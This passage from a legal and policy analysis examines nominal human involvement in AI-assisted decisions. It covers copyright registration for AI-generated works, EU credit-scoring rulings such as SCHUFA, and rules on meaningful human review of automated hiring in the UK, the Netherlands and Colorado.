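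The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) quotes the court's conclusion that the Copyright Act "is best read as making humanity a necessary condition for authorship". Several of the Act's provisions make little sense if the author is a program: copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, a widow, widower or child can exercise some of the rights after the author dies, and an application must give the author's nationality or domicile. Thaler also argued that the picture was a work made for hire, where the employer counts as the author of what an employee creates. The court rejected this argument because a human must have authored the work in the first place.

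Thaler's better argument was that he was the author himself because he had built and used the program. Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reported that the court considered it waived. The judges therefore decided who can be an author but, as in his patent case, not how much that person must do.

On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal sets no precedent, and other appeals courts remain free to disagree. But a single office handles every registration in the country and follows the rule, so the law firm Knobbe Martens is about right in practice when it writes, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that the refusal "essentially applies this principle nationwide".

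Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the ruling, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, predicts that the human authorship requirement will have a "thin" practical effect. Few applicants will list a machine as the author, as Thaler did. The harder cases involve applicants who list themselves.

### The duty to disclose and disclaim

In March 2023 the Copyright Office published guidance on registering works that contain AI-generated material. If a work contains more than a trivial amount of such material, the applicant must tell the office and disclaim the material, which means excluding it from the claim.

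The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit, explains the legal basis. The statute lets the office ask for any information that bears on how someone prepared a work or on whether a copyright exists. Since 1909, the office's forms have asked applicants to identify new material. Someone who adds an introduction and drawings to an old novel must likewise disclaim the novel. The office wants only a brief statement, without a list of tools or an estimate of how much each contributed.

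After receiving more than 10,000 public comments, the U.S. Copyright Office addressed the separate question of what copyright applicants may keep in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) summarises the office's view that using AI as an assisting tool does not harm a copyright, but that prompts alone do not make anyone an author because they "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas". A person can still claim a creative selection or arrangement of AI outputs, or creative changes to them.

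### Arranging, prompting and filling in

*Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova, who wrote the text and generated the pictures with the image program Midjourney, using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The US Copyright Office registered the book without knowing about Midjourney. When it found out, it cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one, which covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected the images and arranged them with the text. The new registration does not cover the individual images, although the office accepted that Kashtanova's edits to some of them could count as human authorship.

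Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. That September he applied to register it with the US Copyright Office, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. The office knew from national news coverage that he had used AI, so an examiner asked to see his prompts. Allen refused to share them, comparing this to explaining a magic trick, but described them in general terms. He had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, receiving four images each time. He then chose an image, had the program produce variations and picked one of those, which he retouched in Photoshop and enlarged with other software.

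The examiner agreed that Allen had added "new creative authorship" after Midjourney generated the image, and offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the rest. Allen wanted to register the whole picture, and the office refused his application in December 2022 and confirmed the refusal twice in 2023. It thought he could probably claim copyright in his retouching, but that his prompts gave him no copyright in the rest of the picture.

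In early 2025 the office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had marked out regions of a picture and had an AI program fill them. According to Wikipedia, the claim rested on human selection, arrangement and coordination within a single work. The office had decided against Allen, even though he also made a great many choices. The difference is probably that Allen, as the office described his process, could only accept or reject an entire image at each stage. Someone who works region by region decides what goes where, much as Kashtanova did on a page.

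None of the three people was involved only nominally. Even Allen, like the researchers behind DN1, changed the result, whether or not the law gives him copyright in it.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

Allen sued the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024. He argues that photographers get copyright in pictures that owe a good deal to luck, while the office demands precise control from people who use AI. He also relies on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), in which a court suggested that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder may adopt the resulting slip as their own.

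The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the slip is at least the copyist's own work, whereas Allen wants to adopt what a machine made. It compares him to a collector who commissions a painting and sends back several attempts before accepting one, which does not make the collector the painter. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a court held that a woman who told programmers what their software should do, but wrote none of the code, was not an author. The number of prompts doesn't help Allen either, because US copyright does not reward effort as such. The office says that 624 attempts suggest, if anything, that he could not control the output.

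Its evidence on control comes partly from other people's prompts. The prompt "Celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers. Another prompt asked for an elderly woman in a Star Trek spaceship and produced a woman who did not look elderly, in a generic science-fiction setting. Midjourney warned in its instructions that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce an image with a cake.

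This is good evidence about Midjourney in 2022 but a weaker guide to current image models. The office notes that the record contains no evidence that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how the program handled the 624th, and it says the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users revise an image in plain English. If a model keeps a picture and changes only what the user asks, the argument from randomness is much weaker. The comparison with a commissioned artist would still hold, because asking for a bluer sky does not make a collector the painter.

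Both sides have finished their written arguments. McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no later ruling is known. The Copyright Office argues that even if Allen wins, the court could only tell it to reconsider his application, not order it to register the picture.

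A second lawsuit, by Ankit Sahni, may be harder for the office to answer. Sahni used an AI program to render his photograph of a sunset in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and sued in May 2026 after the office repeatedly refused to register the result. His photograph underlies the whole image, so it is unclear what he should disclaim. IP & Media Law Updates reports that critics accuse the office of saying it judges each case on its facts but in practice refusing whenever AI shaped the expressive elements. The office can point to thousands of registrations for works made with AI, but these exclude whatever the software generated, which is the part Allen and Sahni want to register.

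### What a small edit earns

Suppose a publisher uses AI to generate a book cover showing a castle, a forest and a moon, then has an employee repaint the moon so that the publisher can claim a human author. If the publisher honestly discloses what the AI generated when it registers the cover, the registration covers only the repainted moon. A rival can copy the castle and the forest and paint a different moon without infringing the publisher's copyright. To own the castle as well, the publisher needs a person to paint it.

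Copyright protection grows with the human contribution, unlike patent protection, where one name on a form can secure an entire invention. A human step added only to satisfy the authorship rule therefore earns protection for little more than that step, which removes most of the reason for adding it.

A publisher still has some reason to make small human edits to an AI-generated image. A pirate who reproduces the whole cover also reproduces the moon, so the publisher can sue over that part. If the publisher never released the unedited image, others may be unable to tell which parts are free to copy. The disclaimer is unlikely to help them, since the Copyright Office accepts descriptions as short as "new artwork" and "some preexisting material". A few edits scattered across a picture could therefore discourage people from copying any of it. The edits would need at least a minimal degree of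 creativity, which is a low standard.

Nobody appears to have counted how many people make edits only to qualify for copyright. Knobbe Martens advises applicants to "thoroughly document meaningful human creative contribution", but this is weak evidence of the practice because the same advice would help an honest artist. Allen's behaviour is slightly better evidence, and it suggests that such edits gain an applicant little. He could probably have registered his retouching but chose years of litigation instead, though he is not a typical applicant.

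Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (2026) reports that India's copyright office found Thaler's picture original enough that month. The office asked whether a legally recognised person had supplied the inputs, then configured and started a "non-trivial generative process". It refused the application only because Thaler had named DABUS as the author. On that reasoning, a person who sets up and runs a program might claim the whole image by entering their own name, which makes a nominal author much more useful in India than in the United States.

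The same month, South Korea's largest music copyright society dropped its ban on songs containing AI. It now pays royalties on such songs if a human played a substantial part in writing, composing or arranging them. If a song that passes this test earns full royalties, songwriters have a reason to exaggerate their part. The society requires applicants to identify the AI tools they used and certify that the disclosure is accurate.

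### Keeping quiet about AI

Limiting copyright to the human-made part of a work is effective only if the applicant discloses the AI-generated part. An applicant who doesn't can get a certificate that names a human as the author of everything. The US Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies mainly on what applicants tell it. News coverage of a prize can reveal that a work was made with AI, but few applicants win such prizes. The Office therefore depends on applicants much as the patent office does, which presumes that the named inventors are correct.

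The people who contribute least to a work have the most to gain from hiding their use of AI. Suppose owning the whole work is worth V, the human part accounts for a share h of that value, and the chance that someone exposes the use of AI is r. An applicant who discloses the AI use gets hV. If exposure means losing everything, an applicant who hides it can expect V × (1 − r), which is more than hV whenever r is less than 1 − h. An artist who contributed nine tenths of the value does better by disclosing if the risk of exposure is above 10 percent. For someone who contributed one tenth, the risk would have to be above 90 percent.

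An applicant who is found to have left out the AI's role may also keep part of the registration. Kashtanova ended up with a registration for the same contribution that an application disclosing the AI use would have covered, so the omission led to no loss apart from the legal trouble. Kashtanova and Allen both applied before the office issued its AI guidance, and neither necessarily meant to mislead anyone. Courts can be stricter. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a judge invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had made.

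No published figure shows how often applicants disclose AI material. The U.S. Copyright Office had registered "hundreds" of works containing it by January 2025 and reported "thousands" a year later. Tech Jack Solutions attributes a figure of more than 7,000 to Perlmutter's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026, but does so in a timeline that misdates the Supreme Court's order in Thaler's case by over two months, so the number may not be reliable. If the number is right, it is roughly 0.4 percent of all applications since the guidance came out in March 2023.

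That figure does not show how often applicants disclose AI-generated material when they should, although it seems low when so many people use AI. To calculate a disclosure rate, researchers would need to know how many applications contained enough AI-generated material to require a disclaimer, especially among those that do not mention it. An anonymous survey of recent applicants might give a rough estimate.

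## Credit decisions: the bank employee who follows the score

A patent applicant names a human to obtain a right, whereas a lender in the European Union may involve one to try to avoid legal duties. EU data protection law places extra duties on lenders whose computers decide alone, so a lender may have an employee confirm each result.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's highest court interprets this right as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains.

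The prohibition has three exceptions. A computer may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let applicants contest the decision, give their point of view and have a human intervene. Under any of the exceptions, the lender must also give applicants "meaningful information about the logic involved".

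If an employee really takes part in the decision, it is no longer "solely" automated and these duties no longer apply. As an illustration, suppose a lender turns down 1,000 applications a month. If it admits that a computer decides, and 3 percent of the refused applicants ask for a person to review their case, an employee who spends twenty minutes on each review will need ten hours. An employee who clicks "confirm" on all 1,000 refusals, at ten seconds each, will need less than three. Having a person confirm every refusal can therefore take less staff time than having one review only the disputed cases.

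In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, Europe's data protection authorities warn companies against "fabricating human involvement" and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. On that reading, Article 22 still applies to a lender whose employee only clicks "confirm". But a refused applicant has no way to find out what the employee did.

### The SCHUFA judgment

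SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. It puts each person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group has. It holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*.

SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman known in the court papers as OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020.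 She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

If SCHUFA was right that only the bank decided, OQ had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but had made no decision, and the bank did not know the calculation.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, closed this gap. The court held that the word "decision" covers a calculated score. SCHUFA's computers produced the score by themselves, so it was solely automated. It also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. So where a lender draws strongly on the score, calculating it is itself the automated decision, and the agency needs one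 of the three exceptions. The judges reasoned that treating scoring as mere preparation for someone else's decision would let companies circumvent Article 22.

The court treated the decision as made before any bank employee was involved, so it did not have to ask whether an employee's review was genuine.

### Influence instead of presence

The main strength of this approach is that a lender cannot change what counts as the decision by adding a signature. If a bank employee looks at every application but refuses nearly everyone with a poor score, the score still counts as the decision.

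A high refusal rate is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, however. People with poor scores often have missed payments or heavy debts, and a careful loan officer who had never seen the score might refuse them too. The influence of a score is the difference it makes to otherwise identical applications:

influence = P(refusal with a poor score) − P(refusal of the same application with a good score)

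Suppose two banks each refuse 98 percent of applicants with poor scores. The first would have refused only 10 percent of them if their scores had been good, so the score's influence is 88 percentage points. The second bank's officers study payslips and account statements, and would have refused 90 percent of them even with good scores, so the influence is 8 points. Only the first bank draws strongly on the score, although both refuse "in almost all cases".

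According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Wiesbaden court went beyond the refusal rate and observed that a poor score led to refusal even where the loan otherwise seemed worthwhile. This sounds like the first bank, but the court described banking practice without measuring it, and the CJEU took the observation as given.

The judgment also moves duties to the company that produces the score. That makes sense for explanations, since the agency knows its own model, but less sense for the prohibition, because the agency does not control how its customers use the score. SCHUFA could send the same number to both banks in the example and, on the court's reasoning, would be making an automated decision in one case but not the other.

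A bank that builds its own scoring model and pays a clerk to confirm the results controls both the model and the decision, so the gap that worried the court does not arise. A refused applicant could still argue that calculating the score was the decision, since the court defined that word broadly. But the judges tied their concern about circumvention to cases with three parties. If the argument failed, the applicant would have to show that the clerk's review was not real, which is also the issue under the UK's revised test of "meaningful human involvement".

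### How strong is "strongly"?

The CJEU set no threshold, and German courts soon disagreed about what an applicant must prove. PayTechLaw describes three regional courts that took a broad view. The Bayreuth court presumed that the score had a determining influence because of SCHUFA's central role in the credit market, and awarded the claimant 3,000 euros for several violations. The Bamberg court relied on letters from banks and on the fact that businesses pay for the score. The Leipzig court held that an abstract risk of influence was enough. SCHUFA announced appeals against all three rulings.

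Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg demanded specific proof that the score had determined the refusal. They noted that German law already requires lenders to consider income and assets too. *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), a Bavarian ruling, also holds that showing the score might have influenced the decision is not enough. An applicant could hardly ever meet this standard, because the bank holds the evidence.

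In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice made it much easier to prove that a score was decisive. According to Pfitzer's *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the claimant's estimated probability of paying had ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent in answers to the same bank, with no explanation. The court held that such a claimant need only show that the agency sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around that time. Judges must then presume that the score was decisive unless the agency casts doubt on that presumption. Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), a critical commentary on the ruling, calls this the "lightning and thunder rule": if thunder follows soon after lightning, the lightning presumably caused it.

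SCHUFA's side had argued that banks have a statutory duty to assess creditworthiness independently. The court answered that this duty does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice. The same reasoning applies to nominal reviewers generally, because a rule requiring a person to exercise judgment is not evidence that the person did so.

SCHUFA nevertheless formally won the appeal. The court in Dresden had ordered it to explain its weightings without examining whether the score had harmed the claimant, so the Federal Court of Justice sent this case and three similar ones back. Hubrig objects that people can now demand a detailed explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat. That objection to the outcome is fair, but the restriction follows largely from Article 22 itself, which covers only decisions that significantly affect someone. Austria's highest administrative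 court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), likewise asks whether the automated result guided the third party's actions.

The presumption gives SCHUFA a reason to want evidence from banks that their staff considered more than the score. PayTechLaw had already advised lenders to demonstrate a holistic assessment if they want to avoid giving the score a determining role, adding that this "may also include documented human involvement". A lawyer can give that advice in good faith, and it does not prove that any bank stages its reviews. But the easiest documentation to produce would be an employee's name and a time beside each refusal. Judges would learn more from the applications the bank approved despite a poor score than from such records.

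### What a refused applicant can find out

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a ten-euro-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was good, so the refusal made little sense to her.

Her case led to the CJEU's *Case C‑203/22* (2025), which requires an agency to let the person understand which of their personal data it used and how. One way to do this is to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. The agency need not hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. If it claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the applicant's interest. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer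 rights in credit scoring*, question whether the ruling improves transparency. One reason for doubt is that explaining how an agency arrived at a score does not tell the applicant what the bank's employee did with the score.

OQ's case ended under this standard in late 2025, seven years after she complained, and won her a better explanation of the score. According to a summary by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, the Wiesbaden court found that SCHUFA had given her only general information when she was entitled to an individual explanation, and it ordered the Hesse commissioner to take action. PPC Land reports that the commissioner had accepted in 2020 that revealing the weights would harm SCHUFA's business.

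In September 2025, the Hamburg data protection authority announced a fine of 492,000 euros against a lender for breaching the same duty. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain the decisions when the customers asked. The authority fined it for the poor explanations, not for the lack of a human. Stephen Thaler lost his patents because he was open about his software, and a lender that is open about deciding by computer takes a comparable risk. If the Hamburg company had paid someone to confirm each rejection, it could at least have argued that it owed no such explanation.

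### Allowing the computer to decide

Legislators can also reduce the incentive for nominal review by permitting automated decisions on certain conditions. Germany did this on 20 November 2026, when section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act came into force. Germany's data protection authorities read the section as a further exception to the Article 22 ban in a resolution six days later, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). An agency whose scores determine loans can therefore operate lawfully without pretending that someone else decides, although it still needs a general legal basis for using the data.

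In return, the law limits what may go into a score. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) lists age, sex, name, account movements and address data among the excluded information. If these limits applied only to automated decisions, a lender could avoid them by having an employee sign off on the decision. To prevent this, the authorities want companies to consider the reasons behind the limits whenever they justify scoring by their legitimate interests, even when a person makes the final decision. Courts may disagree with the authorities' interpretation.

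The CJEU held in the SCHUFA case that any national exception must still include at least the right to human intervention, to give one's view and to challenge the decision. An earlier draft of section 37a promised a decision by a natural person. *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich verankern*, a submission by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, called this essential. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person moves from a gate to a switch. A reviewer who hears only contested cases can also start confirming decisions automatically, but has an advantage over the clerk who confirms everything, because the applicant may bring information that the software did not have, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else.

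The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which Germany applied from the same day, gives lenders even less reason to add a nominal reviewer. Consumers have a right to an explanation and a review whenever a credit assessment "involves the use of automated processing". That condition omits the word "solely", so a lender that adds an employee must still provide the explanation.

SCHUFA also introduced a new scoring method in March 2026, based on twelve criteria, which it presents as transparent. Hubrig is sceptical of that claim. Even a perfectly clear score would not show how much weight a bank gives it.

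In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to decisions made by computer alone with rules on when companies may make them. It would also allow such a decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a lender that relies on the contract exception risks the objection that its staff could have made the decision, which gives it a reason to keep them nominally involved. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change, and the German authorities were still applying the existing prohibition in late November 2026.

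### American lenders owe reasons, not reviewers

US credit law has no equivalent of "solely", so a lender has the same duties whether a program or a committee of bankers made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has thirty days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "Failed to achieve a qualifying score" does not count as a specific reason under Regulation B. The lender must name the factors that actually lowered the score, even if an applicant would not see how they relate to repaying a loan.

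A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the refusal relies on a credit agency's report. The lender's notice must then state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain the specific reasons. American lenders must therefore include SCHUFA's defence in these refusal letters. It does less harm there because the lender must give the reasons itself and cannot refer the applicant back to the agency. A lender that buys a score therefore needs the seller to supply the main factors behind it.

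Adding a nominal reviewer does not exempt an American lender from any of this, and it may increase the lender's legal risk. Employees who can override the score may do so more often for white applicants than for black ones. The federal agencies' fair lending examination procedures therefore list a lack of clear guidance on "credit scoring overrides" as a warning sign. A lender worried about discrimination claims has reason to limit its employees' discretion or remove them from routine decisions.

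So there is little reason to expect US consumer lenders to employ reviewers only to make decisions look human. This is consistent with the view that Article 22 creates the incentive in Europe, but the comparison is based only on the texts of the laws. Nobody appears to have counted the employees who confirm scores in either market. A good test would be whether a lender that uses the same software in both markets has European staff approve refusals that its American branch issues automatically.

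A similar problem arises in American law, where the reason a lender gives for refusing credit can be nominal. Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists common grounds for refusal, and a lender whose model uses hundreds of variables may be tempted to tick the closest one. An applicant who is told "insufficient length of employment" cannot check whether that was the true reason, just as OQ could not check SCHUFA's weights.

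### Do loan officers improve on the score?

Banks call it a low-side override when an employee grants a loan to someone whose score is too low, and a high-side override when an employee refuses someone whose score is good enough. There seem to be no published figures on how often employees at SCHUFA's client banks do either, although such figures would do much to settle the German lawsuits.

Even with the figures, it would be hard to tell whether the overrides were sound. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid a low-side loan, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Comparing default rates on low-side and ordinary loans is also misleading, because low-side loans are expected to default more often. If a repaid loan earns the bank m and a default costs it L, lending pays as long as the chance of default is below m / (m + L). With a profit of 300 euros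 and a loss of 2,700, the limit is 10 percent. An officer whose low-side loans default 8 percent of the time is therefore making the bank money, even if its other loans default only 3 percent of the time.

The best evidence that a reviewer can help comes from Tobias Berg's *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015), which examined 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. The bank sent an application to its risk management department when hard data, such as income and debts, put it past a fixed threshold. Berg compared applications just above and below the threshold and found that the department's involvement cut defaults by more than half. Unlike a clerk who only confirms a score, these reviewers worked separately from the sales staff and could stop a loan. The default rate does not show how many reliable borrowers they turned away.

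Employees can also change outcomes without overriding a score. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a bank where ratings used only hard data and officers' pay depended on how much they lent. When an application narrowly failed, officers tended to enter the figures again, sometimes several times, until it passed. Loans that needed more attempts were more likely to default. Such a bank could have an override rate of zero even though its officers had considerable influence, most of it harmful. The finding also complicates the SCHUFA test, which assumes the score exists before any bank employee acts.

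*Rise of the Machines* (2025), by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports a randomised experiment at an American car lender that compared human and automated underwriting. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate than loans underwritten by humans. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The algorithm's advantage came from riskier and more complex loans, where lenders might expect human judgment to be most useful. The experiment did not measure what a person adds when reviewing the algorithm's output.

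If the same is true of overrides, a bank that tells its employees to follow the score may make better loans. But it would also give the score more influence, which would bring its lending further within Article 22. To stay outside the article, a lender would then have to let its employees make worse decisions, or keep them in place but make sure they rarely decided anything.

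## Hiring and firing, and laws that test whether review was real

European data protection law restricts "solely automated" decisions about employment as well as lending, so employers have the same reason as lenders to have a person review the software's output. In employment, though, courts and legislators have specified in more detail what that person must do for the review to count.

### Uber's risk team

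On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes the court treated as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, giving drivers a "fraud probability score", and deactivating the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. Deactivation amounts to dismissal, because a driver cannot get work from Uber without an account.

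Uber denied that software dismissed anyone. It said the software only flagged possible fraud, which employees on a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before Uber permanently closed an account. A lower court accepted this account in 2021. The appeal court rejected it and found human involvement in the deactivations little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown enough about what these employees knew or what they did with each driver's case.

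The value of a second reviewer depends on how well both reviewers work. If either of two reviewers can stop a wrong deactivation, and each independently notices an error with probability d, together they catch 1 − (1 − d)² of the errors. That is 84 percent for two careful reviewers with a d of 0.6, but just under 10 percent for two hurried ones with a d of 0.05, and even less if the second relies on the first having looked. A rule that two people must agree is therefore little indication that anyone examined the evidence.

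The Amsterdam judges examined the human review, unlike the EU's highest court in the SCHUFA case eight months later. The company that had organised the review could give the judges little evidence about it.

### Fit scores

Employers in Britain have made a similar argument about hiring. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on recruitment, that most of the employers it dealt with believed their software only supported human decisions. The evidence suggested to the ICO that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

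The software typically analyses an applicant's written answers and test results and gives them a "fit" score, based on how much weight the recruiter has given to qualities such as adaptability. Employers told the ICO that hiring managers check the scores and decide themselves who goes through to the next stage. But the regulator frequently saw signs that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of applicants near the bottom. Some applicants might therefore be rejected without any human assessment, even if successful candidates for the same job were carefully assessed by a person.

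Part of this finding is that the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores. That is weaker evidence than seeing managers ignore applications, but a busy manager has an obvious reason to start at the top of a ranked list and stop when there are enough people to interview. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 percent said they automated rejections entirely. If that figure is even roughly right, many employers reject applicants without even a nominal human reviewer.

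It is also doubtful that the law created these hiring managers' role. An employer needs somebody to choose whom to interview, and would have given that person a dashboard even without data protection law. The manager's click changes nothing for the low scorers, so it meets the first half of the two-question test. It probably fails the second half, because the click is a by-product of choosing whom to interview. The law does give the employer a reason to describe that click as a human decision.

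### One click, 380 rejections

Suppose a recruiter receives 400 applications for one job, already ranked by software. The recruiter opens the top 20, invites five of those applicants to interview, and rejects the 380 unopened applications with one click. At five minutes each, reading 20 applications takes an hour and forty minutes. Reading all 400 would take over 33 hours, and avoiding that work is the main reason to buy the software.

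In the UK, Article 22A of the amended data protection regulation says that a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO reads this as requiring someone who can really influence the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Its guidance gives an example similar to the recruiter with 400 applications, except that the recruiter did not look at all. In the ICO's example, software marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager who has been told to review every score only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

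The recruiter's decisions about the top 20 applicants are probably human ones, if the recruiter weighed the answers and CVs and did not just take the five highest scores. In that case, the recruiter made 20 human decisions and passed on 380 automated ones for the same vacancy in one morning. The fact that the employer's staff chose the weights does not make those 380 decisions human. The ICO says that design work happens long before any decision about a particular applicant and cannot alter that applicant's result.

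British employers may either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in each decision about a candidate, or let the software decide and apply the safeguards in Article 22C, which include a chance to contest the result and have a human intervene. When the ICO published these findings, its more detailed guidance was still a draft open for consultation, but Article 22A is already law.

The Netherlands still applies the original Article 22, which does not contain the phrase "meaningful human involvement". The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, tries to explain the idea under four headings, which are the human, the technology and its design, the process, and governance, though it is not meant as a checklist. Its most useful part covers facts that are available to a reviewer but not to the software. For example, an algorithm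 flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. The authority warns that if reviewers cannot take such facts into account, their assessment may not be meaningful and the decision could still count as solely automated.

The draft also describes how a score can sway a reviewer who has room to disagree. An assessor leaves an interview convinced that the applicant lacks leadership, then learns that the software scored the applicant a nine for leadership based on the cover letter. With only experience and a feeling to set against an exact number, the assessor may give way. But the authority accepts that some criteria, such as a minimum number of years of experience, suit software better, and that people have biases an algorithm may lack.

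On this approach the 380 rejections fail as clearly as they do in Britain, since no assessor considered anything about those applicants. But the consequence is harsher, because under Article 22 the rejections are unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The European guidelines of 2018 accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to produce a shortlist before it can sign a contract with anyone. One person could review 400 applications in about a week, so an employer with that many has a much weaker excuse.

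### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that "materially influences" an important decision about, for example, a job, a home or a loan. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, which it can do by ranking or scoring people. The law can still apply to an employer when a person makes the decision.

Influence still has to be proved, a problem that had divided the German courts in the SCHUFA lawsuits. Colorado's attorney general addressed it in rules adopted on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the central provision: an output that ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. If the recruiter saw the score,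 the state assumes it influenced the decision unless the employer shows otherwise.

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output, and had the authority, enough knowledge of the subject and the time reasonably needed to do so. Evidence that the employer decided against the output also helps. These conditions are close to the usual definition of meaningful involvement in the debate over automated decisions, but here the employer has to document them.

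In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

Our recruiter falls between these two. The presumption covers all 400 applicants, including the 20 whose applications the recruiter read. The employer has a fair chance of rebutting it for those 20, although the recruiter opened their files because of the ranking. For the other 380, the employer has nothing to rebut it with. Configuring the software to hide everyone below twentieth place, so that the recruiter never sees the low scores, would probably not help, because the statute counts "constraining" a decision as a way of affecting it. The attorney general's August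 draft also already presumed influence where an output narrows the set of options or sets a threshold, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026).

Each of the 380 is then entitled to an explanation of the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also required the employer to describe what any human reviewers did. This employer, if honest, would have to write that nobody opened the application. A rejected applicant can also ask for "meaningful human review" as far as that is commercially reasonable. The statute defines this as review by a trained person who can overturn the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence and "does not default to the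 system output". Under the adopted rules, the employer must complete the review within 45 days and without help from AI.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and an employer has 60 days to correct a violation.

### Corroboration in California

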